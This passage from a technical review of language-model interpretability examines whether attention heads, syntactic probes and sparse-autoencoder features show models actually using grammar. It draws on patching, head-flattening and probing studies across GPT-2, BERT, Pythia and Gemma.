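Oskin then tested whether the text that heads attended to helped to forecast the model's next word. Oskin started with a simple forecast from word statistics, added rules that copied a word from the attended text, and measured how much more often the forecast matched the model's next word. The ranges come from two halves of a set of novels.

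| Where the copied word comes from | Gain in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Heads reading the current token, the previous one or those 9–16 back | At most 0.08 |
| Heads reading 17–64 tokens back | 0.27–0.29 |
| Heads reading function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 0.06–0.14 |
| 16 heads that read earlier occurrences of the current word | 1.56–1.60 |
| Latest earlier occurrence, found without attention | 0.59–0.74 |

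Distant function words and punctuation received 17 percent of the non-sink weight but contributed almost nothing to the prediction. By contrast, the 16 heads in the fourth row were much better at selecting which earlier occurrence to copy from than a rule that always takes the latest one, so their attention weights are informative.

Those heads may still be useful despite the low figures for nearby text. A previous-token head supplies information that an induction head needs later, and this test would miss that contribution because it measures only direct copying. Oskin also did not switch off any heads in the forecasting test, so the gains do not show how much Mistral-7B depends on those heads.

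Even when the attended word matters, a head may copy something other than the word's meaning. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) identified five heads in the early layers of GPT-2 that mainly copy the position of the token they attend to. Three of them attend to the start-of-text token, one mostly to the previous token and one across the whole text.

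### Attention that the words alone predict

Some attention depends mainly on which words are present. Adler and colleagues measured how much of a head's output they could predict from this. For each pair of token types (entries in the model's vocabulary), they recorded the average attention from one to the other over a large collection of text. For a new text, they rescaled these averages so that the weights summed to 1, then combined them with the average value vector of each type. The prediction ignores word order, so at "cabinet" it is the same for "The keys near the guard by the cabinet" and "The guard near the keys by the cabinet", although the first needs a plural verb and the second a singular one.

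The difference between a head's real output $z$ and this prediction $\hat{z}$ has two parts:

$$z - \hat{z} = \sum_t (A_t - \hat{A}_t)\, v_t \;+\; \sum_t \hat{A}_t\, (v_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the actual weight on type $t$, $\hat{A}_t$ is the predicted weight, $v_t$ is the type's value in this text, and $\mu_t$ is its usual value. The first sum comes from unusual attention. The second comes from words whose vectors have changed in context, for example when the vector for "guard" now includes information about "keys". An attention map shows only $A_t$, so it cannot reveal the second source.

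Adler and colleagues measured both parts in GPT-2 on four kinds of prompt. A total of 0 means that the real and predicted outputs point in the same direction. They also replaced every head's output with the prediction and recorded how much the loss rose.

| Prompt | Unusual attention | Changed values | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, with a repeated stretch to continue | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 |
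| Five examples of a task, then a new case | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens, with nothing to continue | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 |

Replacing attention with averages severely damaged performance when the answer depended on the particular prompt. It did less harm on ordinary text, but still enough to show that the model relied on context. The last row shows that unusual attention is not always meaningful. Random tokens produced more of it than ordinary text, although nothing in them could help predict the next token. Adler and colleagues attribute this to token combinations that differ greatly from those in the text they used to compute the averages.

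Early in training, attention carried almost no information specific to the context. The researchers made the same replacement for the 1,000 most frequent token types in three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It barely changed the loss over about the first 100 training steps, even though the models were improving quickly. Their heads were still attending to types roughly in proportion to how often they occurred. The increase in loss from the replacement began to grow at around step 128 and climbed sharply as induction heads formed.

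### Checking weights by intervention

Defenders of attention analysis can accept all this and treat an attention map as a hypothesis to test. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how doubts raised in 2019 encouraged researchers to switch off heads instead of only looking at them. It recounts a study from that year by Serrano and Smith, in which removing the words with the most attention often had little effect, while removing words with little attention sometimes caused serious errors.

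However, the intervention has to match the claim. Switching off a head shows whether the model relies on that head, not whether it relies on the word with the largest weight. To test the weight, researchers have to change it while leaving the rest of the head alone, as Oskin did with the sinks. Interventions can also contradict a guess based on attention maps. In Gemma 2B, the head with the largest effect on verb agreement spread its weight over the sentence, while a head that concentrated on the subject mattered less, although someone comparing their maps would probably have judged it the more important of the two.

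Measures built from attention can still narrow the search for the heads a model relies on. When Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far their average output departed from the prediction, the top 20 included three of the four induction heads that earlier research had identified in one well-studied circuit. The top 20 also included five of that circuit's eleven "name movers", which copy a person's name to where the model needs it. In a separate test, they chose heads by the size of this departure on prompts containing examples of a task, then added the departures to the model's running vector on new prompts. The model then performed the task about as well as when they chose heads by the slower method of intervening on each one.

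## Do the heads that match grammar do grammatical work?

Some attention heads give their largest weight to a word's grammatical partner. One of the BERT heads that Clark and colleagues examined picks out 87 percent of direct objects. The model may use such a head to work out a sentence's structure. But the head may follow a simpler rule that often coincides with grammar, such as attending to the previous word, or it may hardly affect the model's predictions. Disabling the head can help distinguish these possibilities. If the model uses the head for grammar, it should then make more grammatical errors but keep most of its other abilities.

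### Scoring a head against a parse

Clark and colleagues scored BERT's heads by checking whether the parse linked each word to the one that received the most weight. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, do this for one type of relation at a time:

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of this type that the head finds}}{\text{all pairs of this type in the corpus}}$$

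For each type, they report the best head's rate. They call it a UAS, but it ignores the direction of the link and covers only one relation, so it isn't comparable with the UAS of a whole parse.

Earlier studies mostly scored single parse links. Sashida and colleagues had noticed heads that attend directly from a preposition to the verb, so they also scored paths of two or three links. In "He sat on the chair", the parse links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", so the path from "sat" to "on" has two links.

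The same sentence shows how a match rate can mislead. Suppose a head always attends to the previous word:

| Word | Word it attends to | Relation in the parse |
|---|---|---|
| sat | He | Verb and subject |
| on | sat | Two-link path through "chair" |
| the | on | None (both depend on "chair") |
| chair | the | Noun and determiner |

This head finds two of the sentence's four links, plus the path from verb to preposition, without using any grammar.

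One control is the fixed-distance rule that Clark and colleagues used. In *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, McGee and Blank (2024) applied it to the smaller version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2, using parsed newspaper text. For GPT-2, they left out cases in which the head would have had to attend to a later word. The table gives the percentage of links found.

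| Link | Best BERT head | Fixed distance | Best GPT-2 head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.5 | 39.8 | 81.6 | 40.6 |
| Object of a preposition | 82.0 | 34.7 | 76.6 | 34.6 |
| Indirect object | 77.1 | 46.3 | – | – |
| Subject | 60.9 | 46.5 | 66.9 | 48.7 |

A fixed distance clearly cannot explain how these heads find objects. The case is weaker for subjects, which are what agreement depends on.

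Attention sinks can make the score too low. If a head assigns 0.6 of its weight to a sink and 0.3 to the subject, it gets no credit for the subject, because only the largest weight counts.

### What remains without adjacent words

Sashida and colleagues scored three models that generate text (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B) and one that fills in missing words (BERT-large) on a parsed collection of English web text. They then rescored the three generating models without any pairs of adjacent words. Each table cell gives the best head's match rate in percent, first with adjacent pairs and then without them.

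| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and noun ("sat", "chair") | 40.5 → 40.7 | 31.1 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 26.2 |
| Verb and preposition ("sat", "on") | 71.1 → 56.6 | 69.5 → 48.8 | 62.6 → 56.3 |
| Noun and noun ("keys", "cabinet") | 42.3 → 42.6 | 45.1 → 45.1 | 31.8 → 32.0 |
| Noun and preposition ("keys", "to") | 76.4 → 37.3 | 82.9 → 41.5 | 78.8 → 44.0 |
| Two joined words ("guards", "owners") | 39.1 → 39.1 | 47.9 → 47.8 | 45.6 → 45.6 |
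| First joined word and "and" | 45.6 → 37.4 | 51.9 → 36.1 | 48.5 → 31.9 |

The heads matched the two-link path better than the corresponding single link in all nine comparisons when adjacent pairs were included, but in only four when they were excluded. The pattern persists under this control only for the path from verb to preposition, although Sashida and colleagues conclude that the main patterns persist. The match rate for the path from noun to preposition fell by about half, and only 1,022 of its 6,883 examples involved non-adjacent words. The control also doesn't detect heads that always attend to the word two or three positions back.

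In each of the three text-generating models, the best head for subjects found only about 37 percent of them, even with adjacent pairs included, compared with 67 percent in BERT-large. A text-generating model could still track subjects by combining several heads, but no single attention map would reliably show this.

### Flattening the best-matching heads

To test whether these heads matter, Sashida and colleagues flattened the heads' attention, giving all earlier words the same weight. They didn't change the weight on the first token, because disturbing an attention sink can cause damage unrelated to grammar. For example, if a head gives 0.6 of its weight to a start-of-text token and the rest to the five words after it, the token keeps its 0.6 and each word gets 0.08.

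They chose the top 10 percent of heads for the link between verb and noun, the top 10 percent for the path from verb to preposition, and the two sets combined. One test was BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical minimal pairs. The other was LAMBADA, in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. GPT-2 XL lost the following number of percentage points:

| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
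|---|---|---|
| 120 best for the single link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| 120 best for the two-link path | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets combined | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Each loss was larger than the loss from flattening the same number of random heads. The combined set's larger loss is unsurprising, because it contains more heads than either of the other sets. Flattening the path heads caused a far larger loss than flattening an equal number of link heads, which is more informative.

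However, disabling the path heads lowers the model's score by five times as many points on LAMBADA as on BLiMP, which is hard to explain if their role is purely grammatical. Part of the gap may come from differences between the tests. On BLiMP, the model only has to assign a higher probability to the correct one of two very similar sentences, so damage that makes both less probable by the same factor doesn't affect the score. On LAMBADA, it has to pick one word from its whole vocabulary, so even slight damage can lead to a wrong answer. Some of the LAMBADA drop could also come from grammatical errors, because a model that misreads the grammar of a passage may predict the wrong ending.

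The path heads may also serve other functions. About 48 percent of the verb-preposition pairs are adjacent, so ranking heads by this path favours heads that attend to the previous word. Induction heads rely on such heads when they copy a word from earlier in a text. Flattening the path heads could therefore worsen predictions of a passage's last word for reasons unrelated to prepositions. The comparison with random heads does not rule this out, because the random heads match the selected heads in number but not in layer or in how far back they attend. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B, the best-matching heads were mostly in earlier layers, where damage can affect more of the later computation.

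The other two generating models mostly showed the same pattern, in which flattening path heads did the most damage, followed by link heads and then random heads. In Llama 3 8B, though, the gap between the selected heads and random heads was smaller on LAMBADA. Sashida and colleagues did not flatten heads in BERT-large.

Most of the other relations gave similar results. The exception was parataxis, a loose connection between clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing". No head in GPT-2 XL matched more than about a quarter of these pairs, and flattening the best-matching heads did no more damage than flattening random ones. This makes it less likely that selecting heads by their match to a parse would produce large losses whatever the relation. A high match rate helps to find heads that matter, but the losses don't establish that they matter because of grammar.

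Researchers can also choose components by how they respond to grammatical errors, without using attention maps. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used half of the BLiMP pairs for each grammatical phenomenon to find the 1 percent of a model's units that responded most to it. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 20.91 percent in Gemma and 12.72 percent in Mistral, but by only 0.76 percent in DeepSeek. In the first two models, a small set of units therefore has a large effect on grammatical choices. These units are not attention heads, so the losses are not directly comparable with those from flattening.

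### Starting from the choice of verb

Researchers can also start by finding the heads that change a grammatical choice and then check where those heads attend. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did this for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. Their English sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, such as one beginning "The executive that embarrassed". At the last position before the verb, they replaced each head's output with its output from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number.

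Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect. It writes the subject's number along a single direction, although it spreads its attention over the sentence. Unit 2069 in the feed-forward part of the same layer reads that signal and has more influence on the verb than any other unit. A singular subject makes its activation negative, which favours "is", "has" and "was", while a plural subject makes it positive, which favours "are" and "were". Head 7 in layer 17 is also influential, but it pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

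Changing the signal had a narrow effect. In one Spanish example with a singular subject, the singular verbs "era", "es" and "fue" were among the ten most likely next words. After the researchers added the plural direction they had found in English, the plural verbs "son" and "eran" replaced them, while most of the other words stayed in the top ten. This is much better evidence of grammatical work than a drop in benchmark accuracy, because if the head only helped the model predict text in general, the other words should have changed too.

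Yet the head's attention would probably match a parse poorly. Its broad attention makes sense because information about the subject had reached "that" and "embarrassed" by the middle layers, so a later head could get it from those words without attending to the subject noun.

Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with the same function. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference between verb forms in Spanish sentences with plural subjects, but only weakened it when the subject was singular. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested only Gemma models and two languages, so other models may distribute this computation differently across their components.

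Gidi and colleagues ran broader patching experiments across several languages and models. For each language and model, they took the 20 heads with the largest effect on the verb ending and measured where they attended. In languages that inflect verbs for person and number, the heads gave an average of 0.29 of their attention weight to the subject pronoun and 0.69 to words other than the pronoun and the verb's infinitive. The 0.69 includes any weight on sinks, so the heads may focus on the pronoun more than these figures suggest. In languages without such inflection, the pronoun's share was only 0.18.

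English is a useful comparison because its present-tense verbs usually change only after subjects like "she". With those subjects, the set of influential heads was more like the sets for languages with full inflection. These heads therefore seem to respond to the need for agreement, not just to the language of the prompt. When the same head was influential in two inflecting languages, it also divided its attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and other words in much the same way, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But these prompts were short and contained no other noun that could be mistaken for the subject.

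### Sentences with a missing object

Agreement links two words that are both present, but in a filler-gap dependency, a verb's object appears earlier than usual and leaves its normal position empty. In "I know who the man liked", the filler is "who" and the gap comes after "liked", so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it still needs an object such as "him". A model has to track the filler to predict whether a full stop can follow "liked".

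Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether models do this in the same way across seven constructions. These included questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". The researchers ran a pair of matched sentences, one with a filler and one without, and changed the running vector $b$ in the sentence without a filler:

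$$b' = b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the same position in the sentence with a filler, and $a$ is a learned direction of length 1. The formula replaces only the part of $b$ that lies along $a$. If that part records whether there is a filler, the model should now predict a full stop instead of "him".

Directions learned from some constructions also worked on constructions left out of training. They had much less effect on two control tasks, including subject-verb agreement. Transfer was weaker when one sentence had "who" and the other had "what", even within the same construction, although this difference should not affect the grammar. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also lost much of their effect around the first verb of a two-clause sentence, and recovered only towards the second verb. The models therefore share some structure across constructions,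 but it is sensitive to the particular words and the position in the sentence.

Boguraev and colleagues changed the output of whole layers, so their results do not identify which heads carry the information. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched individual heads. In Pythia 1B, heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9 stood out across the filler-gap constructions, and the pattern also appeared in naturally occurring sentences. Sentences about capital cities, with a similar distance between the key words, produced a different pattern. When the researchers strengthened the components they had found, accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, stayed the same or rose. A rise in accuracy is harder to attribute to general damage to the model than a fall would be.

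Other areas of grammar may lack such a common mechanism. Words like "any" and "ever" normally need a negative, a question or another suitable context. Kumon and Yanaka compared eight of these contexts and found that the influential heads and layers varied with the context. They suggest the models have to combine grammar with meaning in a different way in each case.

Their study also gives a reason for caution about learned directions. The training procedure can overfit to the vocabulary of its examples, and its results varied considerably when the test sentences used new words. Patching, which involves no training, gave more stable results. It also found the shared structure that Boguraev and colleagues reported, which makes that structure more credible, but the exact size of the effects they reported is less certain.

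### How the shared structure develops

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) followed how filler-gap dependencies developed in a small model with GPT-2's architecture. The model was trained on roughly as much text as an English-speaking child encounters by age 12, including transcribed conversations with children and subtitles from children's television. Desai and Nair learned directions from questions like "Who did the teacher like?" and from sentences with a fronted object, like "The author, the teacher liked", which are very rare in ordinary English.

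Their score is the logarithm of the factor by which the intervention multiplies the odds of the intended continuation. A score of 3 means the odds are multiplied by about 20, and a score of 8 by about 3,000. For questions, the score rose from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to about 3 after 10 million, and passed 8 at around 50 million. The table gives the scores after 100 million tokens.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on fronted objects |
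|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Fronted objects | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The directions transferred between the constructions but worked best on the one they came from. Desai and Nair expected the common construction to help the rare one more than the reverse, but they found the opposite, and the difference disappeared with further training. They also point out that children are sensitive to these dependencies by about 18 months, long before hearing 10 million words. The shared structure strengthened slowly while the architecture stayed the same, which fits the view that training sets the limit. But the scores come from learned directions, so Kumon and Yanaka's warning applies to them too.

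Kumon and Yanaka found a similar delay using patching without learned directions. Embedded questions such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" are about 15 times as common as constructions such as "Who the dancer is listening to is". In Pythia 1B, patching effects for the common construction were near their final level by training step 4,000, but effects for the rare one were still below their final level at step 10,000.

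### Meaning changes where the heads attend

A head could do grammatical work without relying only on grammar. McGee and Blank tested this with the heads that had best matched the parse. For each type of link, they wrote 50 pairs of sentences with the same structure, one plausible and one implausible. For example, they paired "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" with "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". In the second sentence, "visitor" is the direct object, but "sculpture" is the more natural thing to show.

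They tested four types of link in BERT and three in GPT-2. In every case except the indirect object in BERT, the head gave less weight to the correct link when the sentence was implausible. In four cases, the head also gave more weight to the link with the tempting word. In the implausible sentences, the direct-object heads in both models connected "showed" more strongly to words like "sculpture" than to the real object.

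A head can therefore match a parse in ordinary text partly because grammatical partners usually make sense together, which is a weakness when a model has to follow the structure of an unusual sentence. This doesn't make the heads useless for grammar, since people also use meaning to interpret sentences. McGee and Blank acknowledge that implausible combinations are also rare in training text, so the heads may be responding to unfamiliarity. They suggest testing plausible sentences with unexpected words, such as one about a guide showing a visitor a cyanotype. They measured only attention weights, so it is unclear whether the shift in attention causes the models to make grammatical errors.

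### What would settle the question

The patching experiments show that some heads carry grammatical information that changes a model's choices, but not that heads with a high match rate do so by attending to the right word. To test that directly, researchers would have to change the attention weight on that word alone.

Researchers could start with heads that find subjects at varying distances from the verb. At the end of "The keys to the cabinet", they would move the weight that these heads give to "keys" onto "cabinet", leaving the weight on attention sinks unchanged, and check whether the model switches from "are" to "is". For comparison, they would move the same amount of weight in other heads from the same layers that attend equally far back but do not track subjects. If the match with grammar explains what the heads do, only the change to the subject-tracking heads should switch the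 verb, and predictions that don't depend on agreement should barely change.

The experiment would have to cover groups of heads as well as single ones, because other heads may compensate for the loss of one. It should also include implausible sentences, to test whether the attention shifts that McGee and Blank measured cause errors. The experiment would then combine observation with intervention, which Graichen and colleagues consider the strongest evidence. If moving the attention weight did not affect the verb, the next step would be to examine the words between the subject and the verb, because earlier layers may already have copied the subject's number there.

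## Do models use the parse that can be read out of them?

Patching experiments have shown that single heads can carry the information that decides a verb's form. A parse tree contains much more information, and researchers can recover a large part of one from a model's internal vectors. The model may use this tree to choose words. But the vectors hold so much about each word and its neighbours that a probe trained on parsed sentences could assemble a tree the model never uses.

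### Reading a tree from distances

Much of this work relies on the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. The probe is a matrix $B$ that maps running vectors into a space where the distances between words match those in the parse tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words at one layer, and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links on the path between them in the parse. Training adjusts only $B$, not the language model, to minimize the average gap between the two sides over thousands of parsed sentences.

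In "The old guard left", the parse links "guard" to each of the other three words, so they are one link from "guard" and two links from each other. Ordinary distances can't reproduce this, because "guard" would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of the other words. Squared distances can reproduce it if $B$ puts "guard" at the origin and the other words one unit away along three perpendicular axes, since the squared distance between any two of those words is then $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$.

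Researchers rebuild a tree by joining the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on until every word is attached. They skip any pair that earlier joins already connect. The table shows an example with invented probe readings.

| Pair | Links apart in the parse | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| The, old | 2 | 0.9 |
| old, guard | 1 | 1.0 |
| guard, left | 1 | 1.1 |
| The, guard | 1 | 1.3 |
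| old, left | 2 | 1.8 |
| The, left | 2 | 2.4 |

The first three rows already connect all four words, so the recovered tree joins each word to the next. It contains two of the three correct links, which gives an undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) of 0.67. A rule that always joins neighbouring words would score the same without using any grammar.

Real probes also find a link less often when the two words are further apart. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, with probes trained on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B and on a later layer of BERT-large. When adverbs put a subject three words from its verb, accuracy on that link fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes also did worse on links deep in the tree. At a depth of ten, they were about as accurate as raw distances between the vectors, which need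 no training. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb caused errors. How predictable the words were made little difference. Overall, the probes were still far more accurate than raw distances.

If the parse tree read out by a probe often gives a verb the wrong subject, a model that chose its verbs from that tree would often choose a singular verb after "The keys to the cabinet". If the model correctly chooses a plural verb, it must have information about the subject that the probe misses.

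### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy

If models relied on the trees that probes recover, models with better trees ought to make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntax probes on newspaper text. One was the structural probe, another restricted the matrix to rotating and stretching the vectors, and the last predicted which word each word depends on. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, and fitted a line across the models:

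$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{attachment score} + \text{error}$$

Some models have richer vectors than others, which could raise both their syntax-probe scores and their BLiMP accuracy even if syntax doesn't connect the two. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that estimates the distance between two words of the same part of speech in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. If the control predicts BLiMP accuracy as well as a syntax probe does, the syntax probe's predictive success is hard to attribute to syntax.

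The table gives the results for the structural probe. Adjusted $R^2$ is the share of variation between models that the probe score accounts for, reduced to allow for chance, so it can fall slightly below zero. The p-values in the last three rows are corrected for testing many kinds of grammar at once.

| BLiMP sentences | Slope ($\beta_1$) | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
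| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |
| Agreement of words like "herself" | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |

The overall slope means that a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the links scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. That relation is not statistically significant and accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation. Including the control lowers the slope to 0.109. The other two syntax probes gave overall slopes of 0.127 and 0.000, neither significant.

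The one significant row is not very convincing either. The probe that predicts which word each word depends on showed no such relation for words like "herself". The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, although its training was unrelated to them. With this many comparisons, a few will appear significant by chance.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probe and the model sentence by sentence, using four of BLiMP's harder sets. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate". A model that uses this link should tend to choose the right verb when the probe finds the link and the wrong verb when it doesn't. In three of the four sets, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60 percent of pairs. Scores for whole parses predicted the models' choices no better. Only 8 of the 67 BLiMP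 sets had at least five models whose probes scored significantly higher on the pairs that the model got right.

### How much the null result rules out

These results are good evidence against using a probe's attachment score to estimate how well a model handles grammar. They agree with the review by Graichen and colleagues, in which probes succeeded about as often on grammar that models handle badly as on grammar they handle well.

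Agarwal and colleagues' results are weaker evidence on whether models use a parse at all. With only 32 models, the slope is uncertain. Its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with no relation or with a gain of three points on BLiMP for every ten points on the probe. A comparison between models can also miss a mechanism they all share. If all 32 relied on a parse and differed mainly in how well they handled rare words, the slope would still be close to zero.

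A weak probe could produce the match rate of 40 to 60 percent, which looks like chance, even if the model relies on the critical link every time. For example, if the probe finds that link in 50 percent of sentences and the model picks the right verb in 90 percent, the match rate must lie between 40 and 60 percent. This won't explain every case, because the success rates of probes and models varied widely in the actual tests.

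The probe may also have been reading the wrong layer. For each model, Agarwal and colleagues used only the layer where a probe parsed newspaper text best. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found that two contrasts within a single construction peaked at different layers in all 13 models it examined. Another problem is that the parsing convention attaches the subject of "have alarmed" to "alarmed", although "have" agrees with it. Agarwal and colleagues excluded such sentences from their test of critical links, which left only 236 pairs in one set of 1,000.

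Most importantly, they didn't intervene on the models, so the missing correlation can't show that models ignore the parse.

### Two readings of "After the politician signed the bill"

Garden-path sentences, which at first seem to have one parse but turn out to have another, make intervention easier. In "After the politician signed the bill was...", readers first take "the bill" as the object of "signed", until "was" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. The words up to "bill" allow both parses, so researchers can try to switch the model's parse without changing any words.

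Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, did this in Gemma-2-2b and Pythia-70m, a very small open model. They used 24 sentences like the one about the politician and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song was...". To measure which reading each model preferred, they compared the probabilities of two next tokens. After "signed the bill", a comma fits the object reading and "was" fits the subject reading. After "knew the song", a full stop fits the object reading and "was" again fits the subject reading. Both models preferred the misleading object reading in the "signed" sentences and the correct subject reading in the "knew" sentences.

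To find what drives the preference, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it according to the text that activates it. The effect of switching off a feature with activation $a$ is roughly

$$a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the two probabilities. Hanna and Mueller averaged the slope over several values between 0 and $a$ to make the estimate more accurate, then inspected every feature whose effect passed a threshold. In Pythia, this gave 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences.

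Most were in the earliest layers and only detected a particular word, such as "the". Those in later layers were more grammatical. One responded to nouns that were objects or followed a preposition, another to subjects of clauses like "the song was too long", and another to places where a subordinate clause could end.

Hanna and Mueller then switched off the object features at "bill" and set the subject features there to a high value. They also moved the clause-end signal from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia now preferred "was" to the comma. The opposite changes made it prefer the object reading in the "knew" sentences, while changing equal numbers of random features had no such effect. The features came from 48 sentences, but in a further test the same changes also reversed Pythia's preferences in nearly 16,000 others.

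The results for Gemma were less clean. In the "knew" sentences, the intervention made the full stop more likely than "was", but the full stop still had a probability of only 0.004. Most of the probability went to other words, so the intervention disrupted the prediction as well as switching the reading.

These interventions are much better evidence that models use grammatical roles than a probe score is. Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe to predict whether two words are linked and looked for the features that influenced it most. In layers 3 and 4 of Pythia, where many of the grammatical features are, the probe's most influential features included 35 to 45 percent of those that drove the next-word preference. By chance, the overlap would have been close to zero. At least some of the information this probe uses therefore affects the model's predictions. The result doesn't carry over directly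 to the linear probe that Agarwal and colleagues tested, because Hanna and Mueller's probe was a small neural network.

### Both readings at once

On ambiguous sentences, Pythia activated, on average, more than half of the features for each reading, so features for both readings must have been active at once on at least some sentences. The probe likewise gave both parses a moderate probability in every layer but the last. This is weaker evidence, because the probe also gave some probability to the wrong parse of unambiguous sentences. It is unknown whether the models have any mechanism for recognising that the two readings conflict.

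The list of features is far from complete. Hanna and Mueller measured this with a faithfulness score:

$$F = \text{average of } \frac{m(\text{listed features}) - m(\text{no features})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no features})}$$

For this score, $m$ is the difference between the model's logits for the two next tokens, which are their values before conversion to probabilities. A score of 1 means that the listed features reproduce the whole model's preference. Pythia scored 0.20 on the "knew" sentences, so the features recover a fifth of its preference. It scored 3.48 on the "signed" sentences, where the features produce a preference more than three times as strong as the whole model's, probably because the list omits many features that have the opposite effect. Gemma's scores were only 0.07 and 0.23, respectively. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and more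 than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

The interventions still show that the labelled features matter, but they don't show how the model reaches its decision as a whole. Sparse autoencoders may also miss some of the structure. According to *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the autoencoders' training objective treats the features at each position as independent of those at earlier positions, although context accounts for most of the variation in a model's vectors. For "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, grouping the words by the features that standard autoencoders found in Gemma gave the misleading parse. A method that separates what the context predicts from what each word adds gave the correct one. This comparison didn't involve changing the model's predictions, so it shows only that the choice of tool can affect which parse researchers find.

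### Answering questions about the sentence

A reader who has understood "The boy fed the chicken smiled" knows that someone fed the boy the chicken, and should answer no when asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Hanna and Mueller asked the models two such yes-or-no questions about each sentence. Pythia gave the same answer almost regardless of the question and scored 50 percent. Gemma scored 83.3 percent on the "knew" sentences and 70.9 percent on the "signed" sentences.

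They then searched for the features that influenced Gemma's answers. If Gemma used its earlier parse to answer, these should have included the subject and object features that had guided its next-word predictions. Features found in both groups made up 0 percent of the combined total for the "knew" sentences and 0.2 percent for the "signed" sentences. The most influential features had little to do with grammar. Some promoted "Yes" and responded to phrases like "Of course".

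Switching off features gave similar results. Removing the ten that most favoured the correct reading of the "knew" sentences left accuracy on their questions at 83.3 percent, and the same test on the "signed" sentences left it at 70.9 percent. However, removing the ten features that favoured the correct reading of a third type of sentence lowered accuracy on the "signed" questions to 60.4 percent, and removing those that favoured its wrong reading raised it to 79.2 percent. These are changes of five and four answers out of 48, in the directions expected if the parse mattered.

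So Gemma can answer most of the questions correctly without much apparent use of the features that guided its next word. This is a reason to doubt that a correct answer shows a model has used its parse. Grammar may still play a role, however. Both lists of features were very incomplete, which makes a low overlap more likely, and features that push towards "Yes" or "No" on any question can crowd out weaker ones that depend on the sentence. Something in the sentence must also have raised Gemma's accuracy above chance, but the experiment didn't identify what it was.

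People do badly on such questions too. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) showed participants sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", one word at a time. Participants answered simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, correctly 95.4 percent of the time. On questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", where the expected answer was no, they were right only 37.0 percent of the time. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, scored 78 percent, but it had the advantage of seeing the whole sentence at once.

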